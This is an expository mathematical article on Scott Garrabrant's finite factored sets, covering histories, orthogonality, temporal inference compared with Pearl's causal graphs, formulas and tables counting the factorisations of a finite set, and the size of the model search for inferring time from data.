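# Factored sets: the cost of finding factorisations and the extension to infinite spaces

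## What is a factored set, and how does it give variables an order in time?

A factored set is a set of possible outcomes together with a way of writing that set as a product of separate components, called factors. Every variable on the set depends on some factors and not on others, and that pattern of dependence is enough to define both independence and an order in time. Scott Garrabrant built the theory for finite sets in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. He offered it as an alternative to computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference.

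### Where Pearl starts

Pearl's method takes a list of variables and a joint probability distribution over them, and returns facts about what causes what. It represents each candidate causal structure as a directed acyclic graph, in which the variables are nodes, arrows run from causes to effects, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Every such graph implies certain independences among its nodes, which can be identified using a criterion called d-separation. The analyst finds the independences in the data, keeps the graphs that imply exactly those, and looks for arrows that all the remaining graphs share. Since causes come before effects, the arrows also give an order in time.

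Garrabrant objects to starting from a given list of variables. Someone has to choose the variables before the method can run, and the answer depends on that choice as well as on the statistics. His example is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. He wanted to start with only a set of outcomes and a probability distribution on it.

Running Pearl's method on every variable that can be defined on the set fails, because many of those variables are functions of one another, and causal graphs handle functions badly. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with a list of readings R, their mean M, and a noisy report N of the mean. N is independent of R given M. It is also independent of M given R, because R determines M. D-separation obeys the intersection axiom, under which these two facts would make N independent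 of R and M together, but N depends on them. So no causal graph has exactly the right independences for these three variables, and any attempt to use all the variables on a set will include triples like this one.

### Partitions and factorisations

The collection of all partitions of the set replaces the list of variables. A partition of a set S divides it into non-empty, non-overlapping parts that together cover S. Each partition plays the role of a variable, and its parts are the values. A partition can also be seen as a question about a hidden element of S, with one part for each possible answer. We write X(s) for the part of the partition X that contains the element s. A partition with only one part is called trivial and corresponds to a constant variable.

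Four outcomes are enough to show how everything works. Let S = {00, 01, 10, 11}, and consider three partitions of it:

- X, the first bit: {00, 01} and {10, 11}.
- Y, the second bit: {00, 10} and {01, 11}.
- V, whether the two bits are equal: {00, 11} and {01, 10}.

A factorisation of a set S is a set B of non-trivial partitions of S, called factors, such that any choice of one part from each factor has exactly one element in common. Equivalently, the map that sends each s in S to the tuple of parts b(s), where b(s) is the part of factor b containing s, is a bijection from S to the Cartesian product of the factors. The size of S is therefore the product of the numbers of parts in the factors. Garrabrant regards factorisation as the multiplicative counterpart of partition, since it presents a set as a product rather than as a disjoint union.

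The pair {X, V} passes the test. "First bit 0, bits equal" picks out 00, and the other three combinations pick out 01, 11 and 10. X alone fails because "first bit 0" picks out both 00 and 01. All three partitions together fail because "first bit 0, second bit 0, bits unequal" picks out nothing. The pair {X, Y} also passes, and it is one of the four factorisations of a four-element set.

A factored set is a pair F = (S, B), where S is a set and B is one chosen factorisation of it. The definition does not favour {X, Y} over {X, V}. The two bits look more basic than their equality only because of how the outcomes are written down. If the four outcomes were labelled by the first bit and the equality instead, Y would look less basic than V.

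### History, orthogonality and time

When the factors are X and V, every other variable on S can be computed from them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. In symbols, h(Y) is the smallest H ⊆ B such that, for all s and t in S, if b(s) = b(t) for every b in H, then Y(s) = Y(t).

If only finitely many sets of factors suffice to fix Y, there is a smallest one, contained in all the others. Garrabrant proves this by combining elements. Suppose that two sets of factors, C and D, each suffice to fix Y, and take any s and t that agree on the factors that C and D share. Because B is a factorisation, some element r agrees with s on the factors in C and with t on all the others. Since s and t agree on the shared factors, r also agrees with t throughout D. So Y(r) = Y(s) because C suffices, and Y(r) = Y(t) because D suffices. Therefore Y(s) = Y(t), which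 means that the shared factors suffice by themselves. Repeating this step over all the sufficient sets leaves the smallest one.

In the example the histories are short:

- h(X) = {X}, since X is itself a factor.
- h(V) = {V}, for the same reason.
- h(Y) = {X, V}. The first bit alone does not fix the second (00 and 01 share a first bit), and neither does equality alone (00 and 11 are both equal pairs), but the two together do.

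Two variables are orthogonal, written X ⊥ V, when their histories are disjoint, that is, when h(X) ∩ h(V) = ∅. Here X and V are orthogonal, but Y is orthogonal to neither. One variable is before another, written X ≤ Y, when its history is contained in the other's, that is, when h(X) ⊆ h(Y). It is strictly before the other when the containment is proper. Since {X} is a proper subset of {X, V}, the first bit, X, is strictly before the second, Y. V is also strictly before Y, but neither X nor V is before the other.

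The order comes from the factorisation, not from the outcomes. If the factors are X and Y, their histories are {X} and {Y}, so neither comes before the other, and V comes after both. An analyst who has only data must therefore learn something about the factors before claiming any order. Given only the variables X and Y, Pearl's method cannot order them, whatever the data. Garrabrant's method also includes V, on equal terms with X and Y, and that extra variable can make an inference possible.

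Garrabrant and colleagues call this containment time because they read the factors as sources of randomness. If the factors become known one at a time, in any order, a variable with a smaller history never becomes known later than one whose history contains it. MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, gives an example where this definition agrees with ordinary time. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that updates by a fixed rule, with each cell's next state depending on itself and its eight neighbours. The starting board determines the whole run, so the set of all runs has a natural factorisation with one two-valued factor for each starting cell. The history of a cell at step t is the square of starting cells within t rows and t columns of it. A cell at one step is strictly before a cell at another exactly when its step is earlier and it is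 close enough to have influenced the other cell. Garrabrant compares histories to the past light cones of physics, which nest in the same way.

In other cases, this order matches clock time less closely. If one variable is a function of another, its history is contained in the other's, so a summary is never later than what it summarises. The mean of ten independent readings has the same history as the readings, even though it is computed after them. The order reflects which variables are primitive and which are derived, and Garrabrant also accepts this reading. He uses an example based on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial colour words. A symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green, and it is "grue" if it is green and 0, or blue and 1. With number and colour as the factors, colour is strictly before grueness, which gives some formal content to the feeling that grue is a contrived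 concept.

Time can also be defined without referring to factors, since X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. This holds because if h(X) contains a factor that h(Y) lacks, that factor is itself a variable orthogonal to Y but not to X. Garrabrant sees some philosophical significance in this equivalence because it derives time from independence. He also notes that the history of a variable is exactly the set of factors that are before it, which he takes as a partial justification for the names "history" and "time".

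### Why conditioning needs a stricter definition

Most of the independences that matter in practice are conditional, and the simple definition of history fails for these. Suppose two coins land out of sight and a witness reports only that they match. The coins are the factors, and before the report they were independent. The report makes them dependent, because anyone who sees one coin now knows the other.

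A variable's conditional history can't simply be defined as the smallest set of factors that fixes the variable among the outcomes still possible, because there may be no smallest set. If two coins are known to match, either coin alone fixes the first coin's result, but the intersection of these two sets is empty, and the empty set does not fix it. The splicing argument fails here because taking one coin's result from 00 and the other's from 11 gives 01 or 10, both of which the match rules out. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, points out a second problem. One could assign the first coin's result to the first factor and the second coin's to the second, get two disjoint sets, and wrongly conclude that the coins are still independent.

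The remedy is to demand that the splices stay possible. Let E ⊆ S be the event on which one conditions. The conditional history h(X | E) is the smallest set H ⊆ B that meets two requirements:

- H fixes X within E: if s and t are in E and agree on every factor in H, then X(s) = X(t).
- E is a rectangle with respect to H: if s and t are in E, the element that copies s on the factors in H and t on the remaining factors is in E too.

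Mayer explains the rectangle condition through probability. Suppose every element of S has positive probability and the factors are independent. If the factors in H are still independent of the remaining ones given E, then the distribution given E is a product, so E, the set of elements on which it is positive, must be a rectangle. Conversely, if E is a rectangle, then the two groups of factors remain independent given E in every distribution where they were independent before. The condition thus rules out the kind of dependence that the witness's report created. For matching coins, the only set of factors that determines the first coin and satisfies the condition is the pair of coins, so the conditional history of either coin contains both.

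Likewise, X and Y are orthogonal given E when h(X | E) and h(Y | E) are disjoint. They are orthogonal given a variable Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, when they are orthogonal given every part z of Z.

The four-outcome example shows the effect again. With factors X and V, learning that the second bit is 0 leaves 00 ("first bit 0 and equal") and 10 ("first bit 1 and unequal"). These do not form a rectangle, so h(X | Y = 0) and h(V | Y = 0) are both {X, V}. The same holds for Y = 1. X and V are orthogonal, but not orthogonal given Y. In Pearl's theory, two independent causes likewise become dependent once one observes their common effect. Learning that the first bit is 0, however, leaves 00 and 01, which do form a rectangle, and given that event the history of Y shrinks from {X, V} to {V}.

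Conditioning can also make variables orthogonal. In the Game of Life, two cells at a later step may have overlapping histories because both depend on the same few starting cells. Fixing the states of those starting cells leaves a rectangle and removes the starting cells from both histories, so the later cells become orthogonal.

### The fundamental theorem

Nothing so far has needed numbers, because orthogonality is a fact about sets of factors. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects orthogonality to data, which come as frequencies.

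A probability distribution P on a factored set is one that makes the factors independent, so that P(s) is the product of the probabilities P(b(s)) over all the factors b. The theorem is that X ⊥ Y | Z holds if and only if, for every such distribution and for all parts x, y and z of the three variables,

P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z).

The equation is the usual definition of conditional independence, multiplied out so that it is still defined when P(z) is zero. Two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given that third variable in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

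Orthogonality implies independence because variables computed from separate independent sources are independent. The converse is harder. Garrabrant proves it by writing each probability in terms of the probabilities of the factors' parts, which makes the difference between the two sides of the independence equation a polynomial in finitely many unknowns. If the equation holds for every distribution, this polynomial is zero. Garrabrant then uses the fact that polynomials factor uniquely into irreducible pieces to show that the histories are disjoint.

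In the running example, suppose the first bit is 0 with probability 0.6 and, independently, the bits are equal with probability 0.9.

| Outcome | X (first bit) | V (equal?) | Y (second bit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | equal | 0 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| 01 | 0 | unequal | 1 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 | unequal | 0 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| 11 | 1 | equal | 1 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

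Someone who saw only the last column could test all three pairs for independence. X and V, the orthogonal pair, are independent by construction. The other two pairs are dependent, because the outcome 00 has probability 0.54 in both, while independence would require 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.348 for X and Y and 0.58 × 0.9 = 0.522 for Y and V.

There is a gap between this exercise and the theorem, though. The theorem quantifies over every distribution on the factored set, and data reveal only one. A single distribution can contain an independence that the factors do not explain. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with two fair coins as the factors. The first coin is then statistically independent of whether the coins match, although the match depends on both coins and the histories overlap. A slight bias destroys the independence. (They put the bias on the first coin, which in fact leaves it intact;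 the second coin has to be the unfair one. If that coin lands 0 with probability 0.51, the coins match with probability 0.51 when the first is 0 and 0.49 when it is 1.)

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version of the theorem, which shows that such coincidences are rare. If an independence holds throughout even one small open region of the distributions on a factored space, the variables are orthogonal. An independence without orthogonality therefore occurs only where a non-zero polynomial equals zero, which is a thin set that almost any change in the probabilities leaves. So we can infer orthogonality from the statistics if we assume that no independence in them is a coincidence. Pearl's method relies on a similar assumption, called faithfulness.

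The assumption does fail in some ordinary cases. When all four outcomes have probability 0.25, any two of X, Y and V are independent. No factored set can have all three pairs orthogonal unless the variables are constant. If X were orthogonal to both Y and V, its history would be disjoint from the union of theirs. But Y and V together determine X, so that union contains the history of X, which would have to be empty. Garrabrant concedes that the framework has no reasonable way to treat the uniform distribution on four elements. He expects that distribution to appear often in at least one intended application, reasoning about the probabilities of logical sentences.

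### Factored spaces

*Factored Space Models* restates the theory in terms of products and functions, which most statisticians will find more familiar. Garrabrant and colleagues start with a Cartesian product, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ, which they call a factored space, rather than with a set whose factorising partitions have to be found. A variable is a function on Ω, and a history is a set of indices. They rename orthogonality "structural independence" and the order "structural time". As before, there must be finitely many factors, each a finite set.

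The restatement makes the relation to Pearl exact. From any causal graph with finitely many values per node, Garrabrant and colleagues build a factored space in which d-separation between nodes coincides with structural independence, and being an ancestor coincides with being strictly before. The construction gives each node one factor for every combination of values that its parents can take. For a graph with a single arrow from A to B, both two-valued, the three factors are the value of A, the value B would take if A were 0, and the value B would take if A were 1. The history of A is the first factor and the history of B is all three, so A is strictly before B. The reverse translation is not always possible, because a factored space can represent independences among variables that are functions of one another, such as the readings and their mean, where no graph on the same variables can.

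The single-arrow case also shows that the factored set is often larger than the set of observed outcomes. Three two-valued factors make eight elements, while A and B have only four joint values. For this reason, one usually tries to use data to infer a model, which consists of a finite factored set and a map from its elements to the observable outcomes. Several elements may map to the same outcome, and the factors may include distinctions that never appear in the data.

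## How many factorisations does a finite set have?

The order in time depends on the factorisation, so getting an order from a set of outcomes requires choosing one of its factorisations. A set of four outcomes has four factorisations, a set of sixteen has about 182 billion, and a set of seventeen has only one. One formula explains why these numbers get so large and why they vary so sharply from one set size to the next.

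### Counting by filling a grid

A four-element set has four factorisations. Three of them, {X, Y}, {X, V} and {Y, V}, pair up the partitions X, Y and V from the running example. The fourth is the trivial factorisation, whose only factor puts each element in its own part.

There are no others. The numbers of parts in the factors multiply to 4, so there is either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. The parts of a factor also have equal size, because each choice of one part from every other factor picks out exactly one element of any given part. The size of a part is therefore the number of such choices, which is the same for all parts of that factor. A two-part factor must then split the four elements into pairs. Only X, Y and V do that, and any two of them form a factorisation.

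The same reasoning works for any n. If n = a₁ × … × aₖ, with each aᵢ above 1, then a grid with k axes and aᵢ positions along axis i has n cells, so there are n! ways to fill it with the n elements, one per cell. Each filling gives a factorisation, in which the factor for an axis groups the elements that share a position on that axis. Every factorisation with factors of these sizes comes from some filling.

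It comes from more than one, however, because a partition does not record the order of its parts. Li (2007), in *Prime Graphs and Exponential Composition of Species*, derives the correction. Permuting the positions along each axis produces a₁! × … × aₖ! different fillings with the same factors on the same axes, so n! has to be divided by that product. A factorisation is also a set of factors, with no order among them. If the size a occurs b times, the b factors of that size can go on the b axes of that length in b! ways, which calls for a further division by b!. The number of factorisations with given sizes is therefore

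n! / ∏ [(a!)^b · b!],

where the product runs over the different sizes a. The total for a set of n elements is the sum of these terms over all the ways of writing n as a product of numbers above 1, ignoring order and counting n by itself as one of them.

For six elements, the only products are 6 and 2 × 3. The first gives 6!/6! = 1, the trivial factorisation. The second gives 720/(2! · 3!) = 60. Counting directly also gives 60, because there are ten ways to split six elements into two triples and six ways to match the members of one triple with those of the other. So a six-element set has 61 factorisations.

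The divisor also counts the relabellings of the elements that leave a factorisation unchanged. If m of the n! possible relabellings do so, each distinct result appears m times, and there are n!/m results. Baddeley, Praeger and Schneider describe these m relabellings in *Identifying Cartesian decompositions preserved by transitive permutation groups*. In a grid of two rows and three columns, they permute the rows and permute the columns, which gives 2! × 3! = 12. They cannot exchange the rows with the columns, because there are different numbers of them. Factors of the same size can be exchanged, which is why the divisor includes b!. For {X, Y} there are eight such relabellings, the same as the symmetries of a square, so there are 24/8 = 3 factorisations with two two-part factors.

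Eight elements have three kinds of product:

- 8 gives 1.
- 2 × 4 gives 40,320/(2! · 4!) = 840.
- 2 × 2 × 2 gives 40,320/((2!)³ · 3!) = 840.

The total is 1,681. Twelve elements have four:

- 12 gives 1.
- 2 × 6 gives 479,001,600/(2! · 6!) = 332,640.
- 3 × 4 gives 479,001,600/(3! · 4!) = 3,326,400.
- 2 × 2 × 3 gives 479,001,600/((2!)² · 2! · 3!) = 9,979,200.

The total is 13,638,241.

Garrabrant was surprised to find these totals missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). He added them on 30 April 2021 as entry A338681, *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021). (The entry prints the formula's last term as b^j!, a slip for b_j!.) Factorisations had already been studied under other names, although Garrabrant, in the talk that MIRI transcribed, took the gap as a sign that nobody had really studied them. Group theorists called them "Cartesian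 decompositions", a concept that L. Kovács introduced, according to *Three types of inclusions of innately transitive permutation groups into wreath products*. Maia and Méndez, in *On the arithmetic product of combinatorial species*, counted the ordered version, which they call a k-rectangle, and Li later divided out the order. None of them used factors to define history and time.

### Why the count jumps about

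The table gives the OEIS totals for some sizes n up to 24. The second column is the number of ways of writing n as a product, and the last column is the number of partitions of the set.

| Elements n | Products | Factorisations | Partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 61 | 203 |
| 8 | 3 | 1,681 | 4,140 |
| 10 | 2 | 15,121 | 115,975 |
| 12 | 4 | 13,638,241 | 4,213,597 |
| 16 | 5 | 181,880,899,201 | 10,480,142,147 |
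| 17 | 1 | 1 | 82,864,869,804 |
| 20 | 4 | 3,379,365,788,198,401 | 51,724,158,235,372 |
| 22 | 2 | 14,079,294,028,801 | 4,506,715,738,447,323 |
| 24 | 7 | 4,454,857,103,544,668,620,801 | 445,958,869,294,805,289 |

A prime number has no product except itself, so a set of prime size has only the trivial factorisation. That factorisation is useless for ordering variables. With a single factor, every variable that is not constant has the same history, so no two of them are orthogonal and none is strictly before another. Adding a seventeenth outcome to a set of sixteen thus removes every factorisation that could have put its variables in order. (A prime number of observed outcomes does not end the inquiry, because a model may have more elements than there are outcomes.)

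Among composite sizes, the count depends on how finely n divides, because a large factor a puts a large a! in the divisor. The only non-trivial product for 22 is 2 × 11, and dividing by 11! leaves a 22-element set with fewer factorisations than a set of 20 or 21 elements. The size 24 splits into 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, whose divisor is only 288. Garrabrant shows that if n is a product of k primes, no factorisation has more than k factors.

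From six elements onwards, every total in the table ends in 1, because the trivial factorisation contributes 1 and all the other terms are multiples of ten. Garrabrant's OEIS entry states more generally that dividing the total by any fixed number leaves a remainder of 1 once n is large enough.

### The cost of counting

Nobody needs to list the factorisations to count them. Andrew Howroyd, a contributor to the encyclopedia, supplied a recursion that builds the sum one factor at a time. Let R(n, k) stand for what remains to be summed when k factors are already in place and the sizes of the others must multiply to n. Then

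- R(1, k) = 1/k!,
- R(n, k) is the sum of R(n/d, k + 1)/d! over all divisors d of n above 1,
- the number of factorisations is n! · R(n, 0).

Each new factor of size d contributes 1/d! because the order of its parts doesn't matter. When nothing is left to split, the 1/k! removes the order in which the recursion picked the factors. For n = 4, the recursion can first choose a factor of size 2 or 4. Choosing 2 gives R(2, 1)/2!, and since R(2, 1) = R(1, 2)/2! = 1/4, this equals 1/8. Choosing 4 gives R(1, 1)/4! = 1/24. The sum is 1/6, and multiplying by 4! = 24 gives 4 factorisations.

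The amount of computation depends on the divisors of n, not on the number of factorisations. For 64 elements, the recursion needs only 22 different values of R, although the total it returns has 86 digits.

### Growth with the number of variables

A set of n = 2^k elements can represent the joint outcomes of k two-valued variables. Such a set has n!/(2^k · k!) factorisations into k two-part factors alone.

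| Two-valued variables k | Outcomes | Factorisations into k two-part factors | All factorisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 840 | 1,681 |
| 4 | 16 | 54,486,432,000 | 181,880,899,201 |
| 5 | 32 | about 7 × 10³¹ | about 4 × 10³² |
| 6 | 64 | about 3 × 10⁸⁴ | about 3 × 10⁸⁵ |

From three variables onwards, each additional variable more than squares the count. Adding a variable doubles n, which replaces n! with (2n)!, or roughly (n!)² multiplied by 4ⁿ, and the divisor 2^k · k! is far too small to compensate. The number of causal graphs also grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, but the analyst has already chosen those variables, whereas finding a factorisation includes deciding which variables should count as basic.

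The natural comparison is with the Bell numbers, which count the partitions of a set. Garrabrant calls his sequence their multiplicative analogue, and the resemblance goes further than the definitions. A partition is a set of non-empty sets. *Counting with Categories Part 2* (2025) turns this description into a formula for the Bell numbers Bₙ:

Σ Bₙ xⁿ/n! = exp(x/1! + x²/2! + x³/3! + …) = e^(eˣ − 1).

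Expanding the right-hand side and reading off the coefficient of xⁿ gives Bₙ/n!. Li proves an exponential identity for products, and applying it to plain sets gives the corresponding formula for the number of factorisations Fₙ:

Σ Fₙ/(n! · nˢ) = exp(1/(2! · 2ˢ) + 1/(3! · 3ˢ) + 1/(4! · 4ˢ) + …).

Here 1/mˢ replaces xᵐ because the sizes of factors multiply, as in 1/2ˢ · 1/3ˢ = 1/6ˢ, whereas the sizes of the parts of a partition add, as in x² · x³ = x⁵. The sum inside the exponential starts at 2 because a factor must have at least two parts. As a check, the coefficients of 1/4ˢ on the right are 1/4! from the exponent and ½ · (1/2!)² from its square, which add up to 1/6 and again give F₄ = 4.

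A finite set can have more factorisations than partitions or fewer, depending on its size n. At n = 8 there are 4,140 partitions and 1,681 factorisations, but at n = 12 there are 4,213,597 partitions and 13,638,241 factorisations. At n = 22 there are again more partitions, by a factor of about 320. Factorisations can outnumber partitions because a factorisation is a collection of partitions, and the same partition can be a factor in many factorisations. The number of factorisations tends to be larger relative to the number of partitions when n has many small divisors, especially when n is a power of two. For example, the 32 joint outcomes of five two-valued variables have about 10²⁶ partitions and 4 × 10³² factorisations.

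### Labelled factorisations and types

All these totals treat the elements as labelled. {X, Y} and {X, V} count separately because they group different outcomes, although both arrange four elements in a two-by-two grid. Two factorisations are of the same type if some relabelling of the elements turns one into the other. Any two factorisations with the same sizes come from fillings of the same grid, so the type is just the list of sizes. A set of sixteen elements has five types:

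| Type | Labelled factorisations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1 |
| 2 × 8 | 259,459,200 |
| 4 × 4 | 18,162,144,000 |
| 2 × 2 × 4 | 108,972,864,000 |
| 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 54,486,432,000 |

The number of types is the number of ways to write n as a product, ignoring order. MathWorld's *Unordered Factorization* gives five for 16, and OEIS's *Multiplicative partitions* gives seven for 24. The number of types grows slowly, with seven for 32 elements and eleven for 64, and almost all of the factorisations come from the different ways of labelling the elements.

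Sixteen outcomes have only five types of factorisation, but a search must still compare individual factorisations, because the data assign a probability to each label. In the earlier example, where the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 had probabilities 0.54, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.36, only {X, V} had independent factors, although {X, Y} and {Y, V} are of the same type.

Other structures can also single out a factorisation. Li works with graphs, in which some pairs of elements are joined by edges. In the product of two graphs, two elements are joined if they agree in one coordinate and their other coordinates are joined. Li uses a theorem of Gert Sabidussi, which says that a connected graph splits into indecomposable graphs in only one way. The graph with edges joining 00 to 01, 01 to 11, 11 to 10 and 10 to 00 is a product along X and Y but not along the other two pairs. Most graphs are not products.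 By Li's figures, only 30,240 of the 251,548,592 connected graphs on eight labelled elements split. The counting formula gives the same number. The 840 factorisations of type 2 × 4 give 35 graphs each, one for each indecomposable graph on four elements, and the 840 of type 2 × 2 × 2 give one graph each.

The labelled total is the number of factorisations an exhaustive search would try, but a search may not need to try them all. Sorting a thousand names finds one of 1,000! possible orders with about ten thousand comparisons. A similar shortcut exists for two-part factors when the probabilities are known exactly. It divides the probability of every other outcome by that of the most likely one. In the example, the most likely outcome is 00, and the ratios are 2/3 for 11, 1/9 for 01 and 2/27 for 10. The largest ratio must come from changing a single factor, so 00 and 11 differ in one factor.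 The factor already found does not explain the next ratio, 1/9, so 00 and 01 differ in another. The last ratio is 2/3 × 1/9, so 10 differs from 00 in both. These differences are enough to reconstruct X and V.

With six two-part factors, the same procedure goes through 64 probabilities in descending order and records a new factor whenever a ratio is not a product of earlier ones. It finds one factorisation among about 10⁸⁴ without trying the rest. It works only if the probabilities are exact and positive, no factor gives its two parts equal probability, and different combinations of changes give different ratios. The elements of the factored set must also be the observed outcomes themselves.

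## What must be searched to infer time from data, and does the search end?

The shortcut for two-part factors works only if the elements of the factored set are the observed outcomes themselves. Garrabrant does not assume this when he infers time. His models allow several elements to map to the same outcome, and he has to consider models of every size with every possible map. He can conclude that X is before Y only if this is true in every model that fits the data.

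An orthogonality database represents the data as two lists of triples of variables (X, Y, Z). The relation X ⊥ Y | Z must hold for every triple in the first list and fail for every triple in the second. The analyst fills the lists from the independences and dependences in the statistics, assuming that no independence is a coincidence. To compare a model with the database, the analyst extends each variable from outcomes to elements by giving each element the value of its outcome. The model fits if every listed relation then holds or fails as the database requires.

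Garrabrant calls a database complete if every triple is on one of the lists, and consistent if at least one model fits it. An analyst should check consistency first, because if no model fits, any claim about order is trivially true of all the models that fit, including both "X is strictly before Y" and "Y is strictly before X". The uniform distribution on four outcomes produces an inconsistent database.

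### The two-bit example

Garrabrant's first example has two bits, X and Y, and a variable V that records whether they are equal. Its database has only two entries: X is orthogonal to V, and V is not orthogonal to itself. The second entry means that V is not constant, since a variable is orthogonal to itself exactly when its history is empty. The database is consistent because the set of four outcomes, factored into X and V, satisfies both entries.

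Garrabrant proves that X is strictly before Y in every model that fits. In any such model, h(X), h(Y) and h(V) denote the histories of X, Y and V.

1. The second bit and the equality together fix the first bit, so h(X) ⊆ h(Y) ∪ h(V). (The paper prints an intersection here, a slip that its next proof does not repeat.)
2. X and V are orthogonal, so h(X) has no factor in common with h(V). Therefore h(X) ⊆ h(Y).
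3. The same reasoning with X and V exchanged gives h(V) ⊆ h(Y).
4. V is not constant, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so h(X) is a proper subset of h(Y).

The argument does not depend on the size of the model or the details of the map, so these four steps cover infinitely many models. They show that V is before Y, but not that it is strictly before, because the database allows X to be constant, in which case V and Y have the same history. Adding the entry "X is not orthogonal to itself" rules out that case and establishes that V is strictly before Y.

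The proof uses only the fact that any two of X, Y and V determine the third, so the variables don't have to be bits either. Group multiplication has the same property, since any two of x, v and y determine the third when y = xv. In *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* (2023), Mayer presents a bachelor's thesis, *Causality with Deterministic Relationships*, which generalises both of Garrabrant's examples to groups.

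### The three-bit example

The second example has eight outcomes, the strings of three bits. X, Y and Z are the first, second and third bits, and V is again whether the first two are equal. The database has six entries:

- X is orthogonal to V.
- X and V are each orthogonal to Z given Y.
- Neither X nor V is orthogonal to Z.
- Z is not orthogonal to itself given Y, which means that the second bit does not completely determine the third.

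Data like these arise when the third bit is a noisy copy of the second. Garrabrant proves that in every model that fits, X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z.

The first part of the argument is much the same as before. Both h(X) and h(V) lie inside h(Y), and since X and V together determine Y, h(Y) = h(X) ∪ h(V). Neither h(X) nor h(V) is empty, because a variable with an empty history would be orthogonal to Z. So X is strictly before Y.

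For the second part, Garrabrant conditions on Y. Two elements with the same second bit but different first bits also differ in whether their two bits are equal. A splice that takes the first bit from one element and the equality from the other therefore has the wrong second bit. For the same reason, conditioning on Y ties the factors in h(Y) together, as the witness's report tied the two coins together, so any history given Y that contains one of these factors must contain them all. The history of X given Y is all of h(Y), and Z is orthogonal to X given Y, so the history of Z given Y contains nothing from h(Y).

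Once Y has a value, then, the factors in h(Y) have no further influence on Z. Yet X is not orthogonal to Z, so in some situation changing one factor in h(X) changes Z, and it can do this only by changing Y. If we hold all the factors outside h(Y) as they are in that situation, Z changes whenever Y does. Every factor in h(Y) changes Y for some setting of the others, so every factor in h(Y) is also in h(Z). The last entry in the database shows that Z can still vary when Y is fixed, so h(Z) also contains a factor outside h(Y), and Y is strictly before Z.

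### Why a model may need more elements than there are outcomes

Garrabrant shows that the three-bit database is consistent by giving a model with twelve elements for the eight outcomes. Its factors are X, V and a third factor with three values, which we can call "0", "1" and "copy". The third bit is 0 or 1 when the third factor has that value, and repeats the second bit when the factor is "copy". Two elements therefore produce the outcome 000, one with the third factor at "0" and one with it at "copy", and the observer cannot tell them apart.

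The six entries don't require the extra elements. A factored set on the eight outcomes themselves also fits. Its factors are X, V and W, where W is whether the second and third bits are equal. In that model the third bit depends on all three factors, but given the second bit it depends only on W.

However, the eight-element model makes W orthogonal to Y, which means that copying errors must be equally common whether the second bit is 0 or 1. Suppose instead that a 0 is miscopied more often than a 1. W and Y are then dependent, and the analyst adds this fact to the database. No eight-element model that can produce all eight outcomes fits the longer database:

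- Any model that fits needs at least three factors: one in h(X), one in h(V), and one in h(Z) but outside h(Y). With eight elements, there must be exactly three factors, with two parts each.
- Each outcome then comes from exactly one element, and the factors in h(X) and h(V) are X and V themselves.
- Given the second bit, the remaining factor must determine the third bit, either by matching it or by being its opposite. If it does the same thing for both values of the second bit, Z does not depend on Y at all, which the database rules out. If it switches, the factor is W, and W is orthogonal to Y after all.

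The next possible size is 12, because 9, 10 and 11 cannot be written as products of three whole numbers above 1. Garrabrant's model is therefore as small as possible for data with unequal error rates. The probability that its third factor is "1" is the rate at which a 0 is miscopied, and the probability that this factor is "0" is the rate at which a 1 is miscopied.

The two models also differ in the range of distributions they can produce. The eight-element model has three adjustable probabilities and the twelve-element model has four, while an arbitrary distribution on eight outcomes has seven. Garrabrant suggests using such differences to infer time directly from the probabilities, without an orthogonality database. A model with k two-part factors has k adjustable probabilities, so if there are more than k + 1 outcomes, its distributions form a lower-dimensional surface within the set of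 all possible distributions. If the data's distribution lay on that surface, that would be evidence about the factors even if the data contained no useful independences.

That case may be common. If the factored set is much larger than the set of outcomes and the map is random, Garrabrant expects no orthogonality among the observable variables, apart from trivial relations that hold because one variable is a function of another. A database built from such data would contain almost only dependences, but both of his proofs rely on orthogonalities.

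### The size of the search

The variables on n outcomes are the partitions of those outcomes, and the Bell number Bₙ counts them. A complete database covers every triple of variables (X, Y, Z), or Bₙ³ triples. Four outcomes have 15 partitions and 3,375 triples. Eight outcomes have 4,140 partitions and about 7 × 10¹⁰ triples. Exchanging X and Y in X ⊥ Y | Z doesn't change the statement, so only about half the triples need checking. Garrabrant's proofs used only two of the 3,375 triples and six of the 7 × 10¹⁰, but someone had to choose which ones to use.

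There are many more models than factorisations. Each of the m elements of a factored set can map to any of the n outcomes, so there are nᵐ maps for every factorisation. With twelve elements and eight outcomes, there are 8¹² maps, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying by the 13,638,241 factorisations of a twelve-element set gives about 9 × 10¹⁷ candidate models.

Most of these candidates duplicate others. A model's elements are distinguished only by their factors and outcomes, so relabelling them doesn't change the model. A search therefore needs only one factorisation of each type. A twelve-element set has four types, which leaves at most 4 × 8¹² candidates. The table gives the corresponding limits for other sizes.

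| Elements in the model | Types of factorisation | Candidates for four outcomes | Candidates for eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 512 | 8,192 |
| 8 | 3 | 196,608 | about 5 × 10⁷ |
| 12 | 4 | about 6.7 × 10⁷ | about 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 16 | 5 | about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 24 | 7 | about 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | about 3.3 × 10²² |

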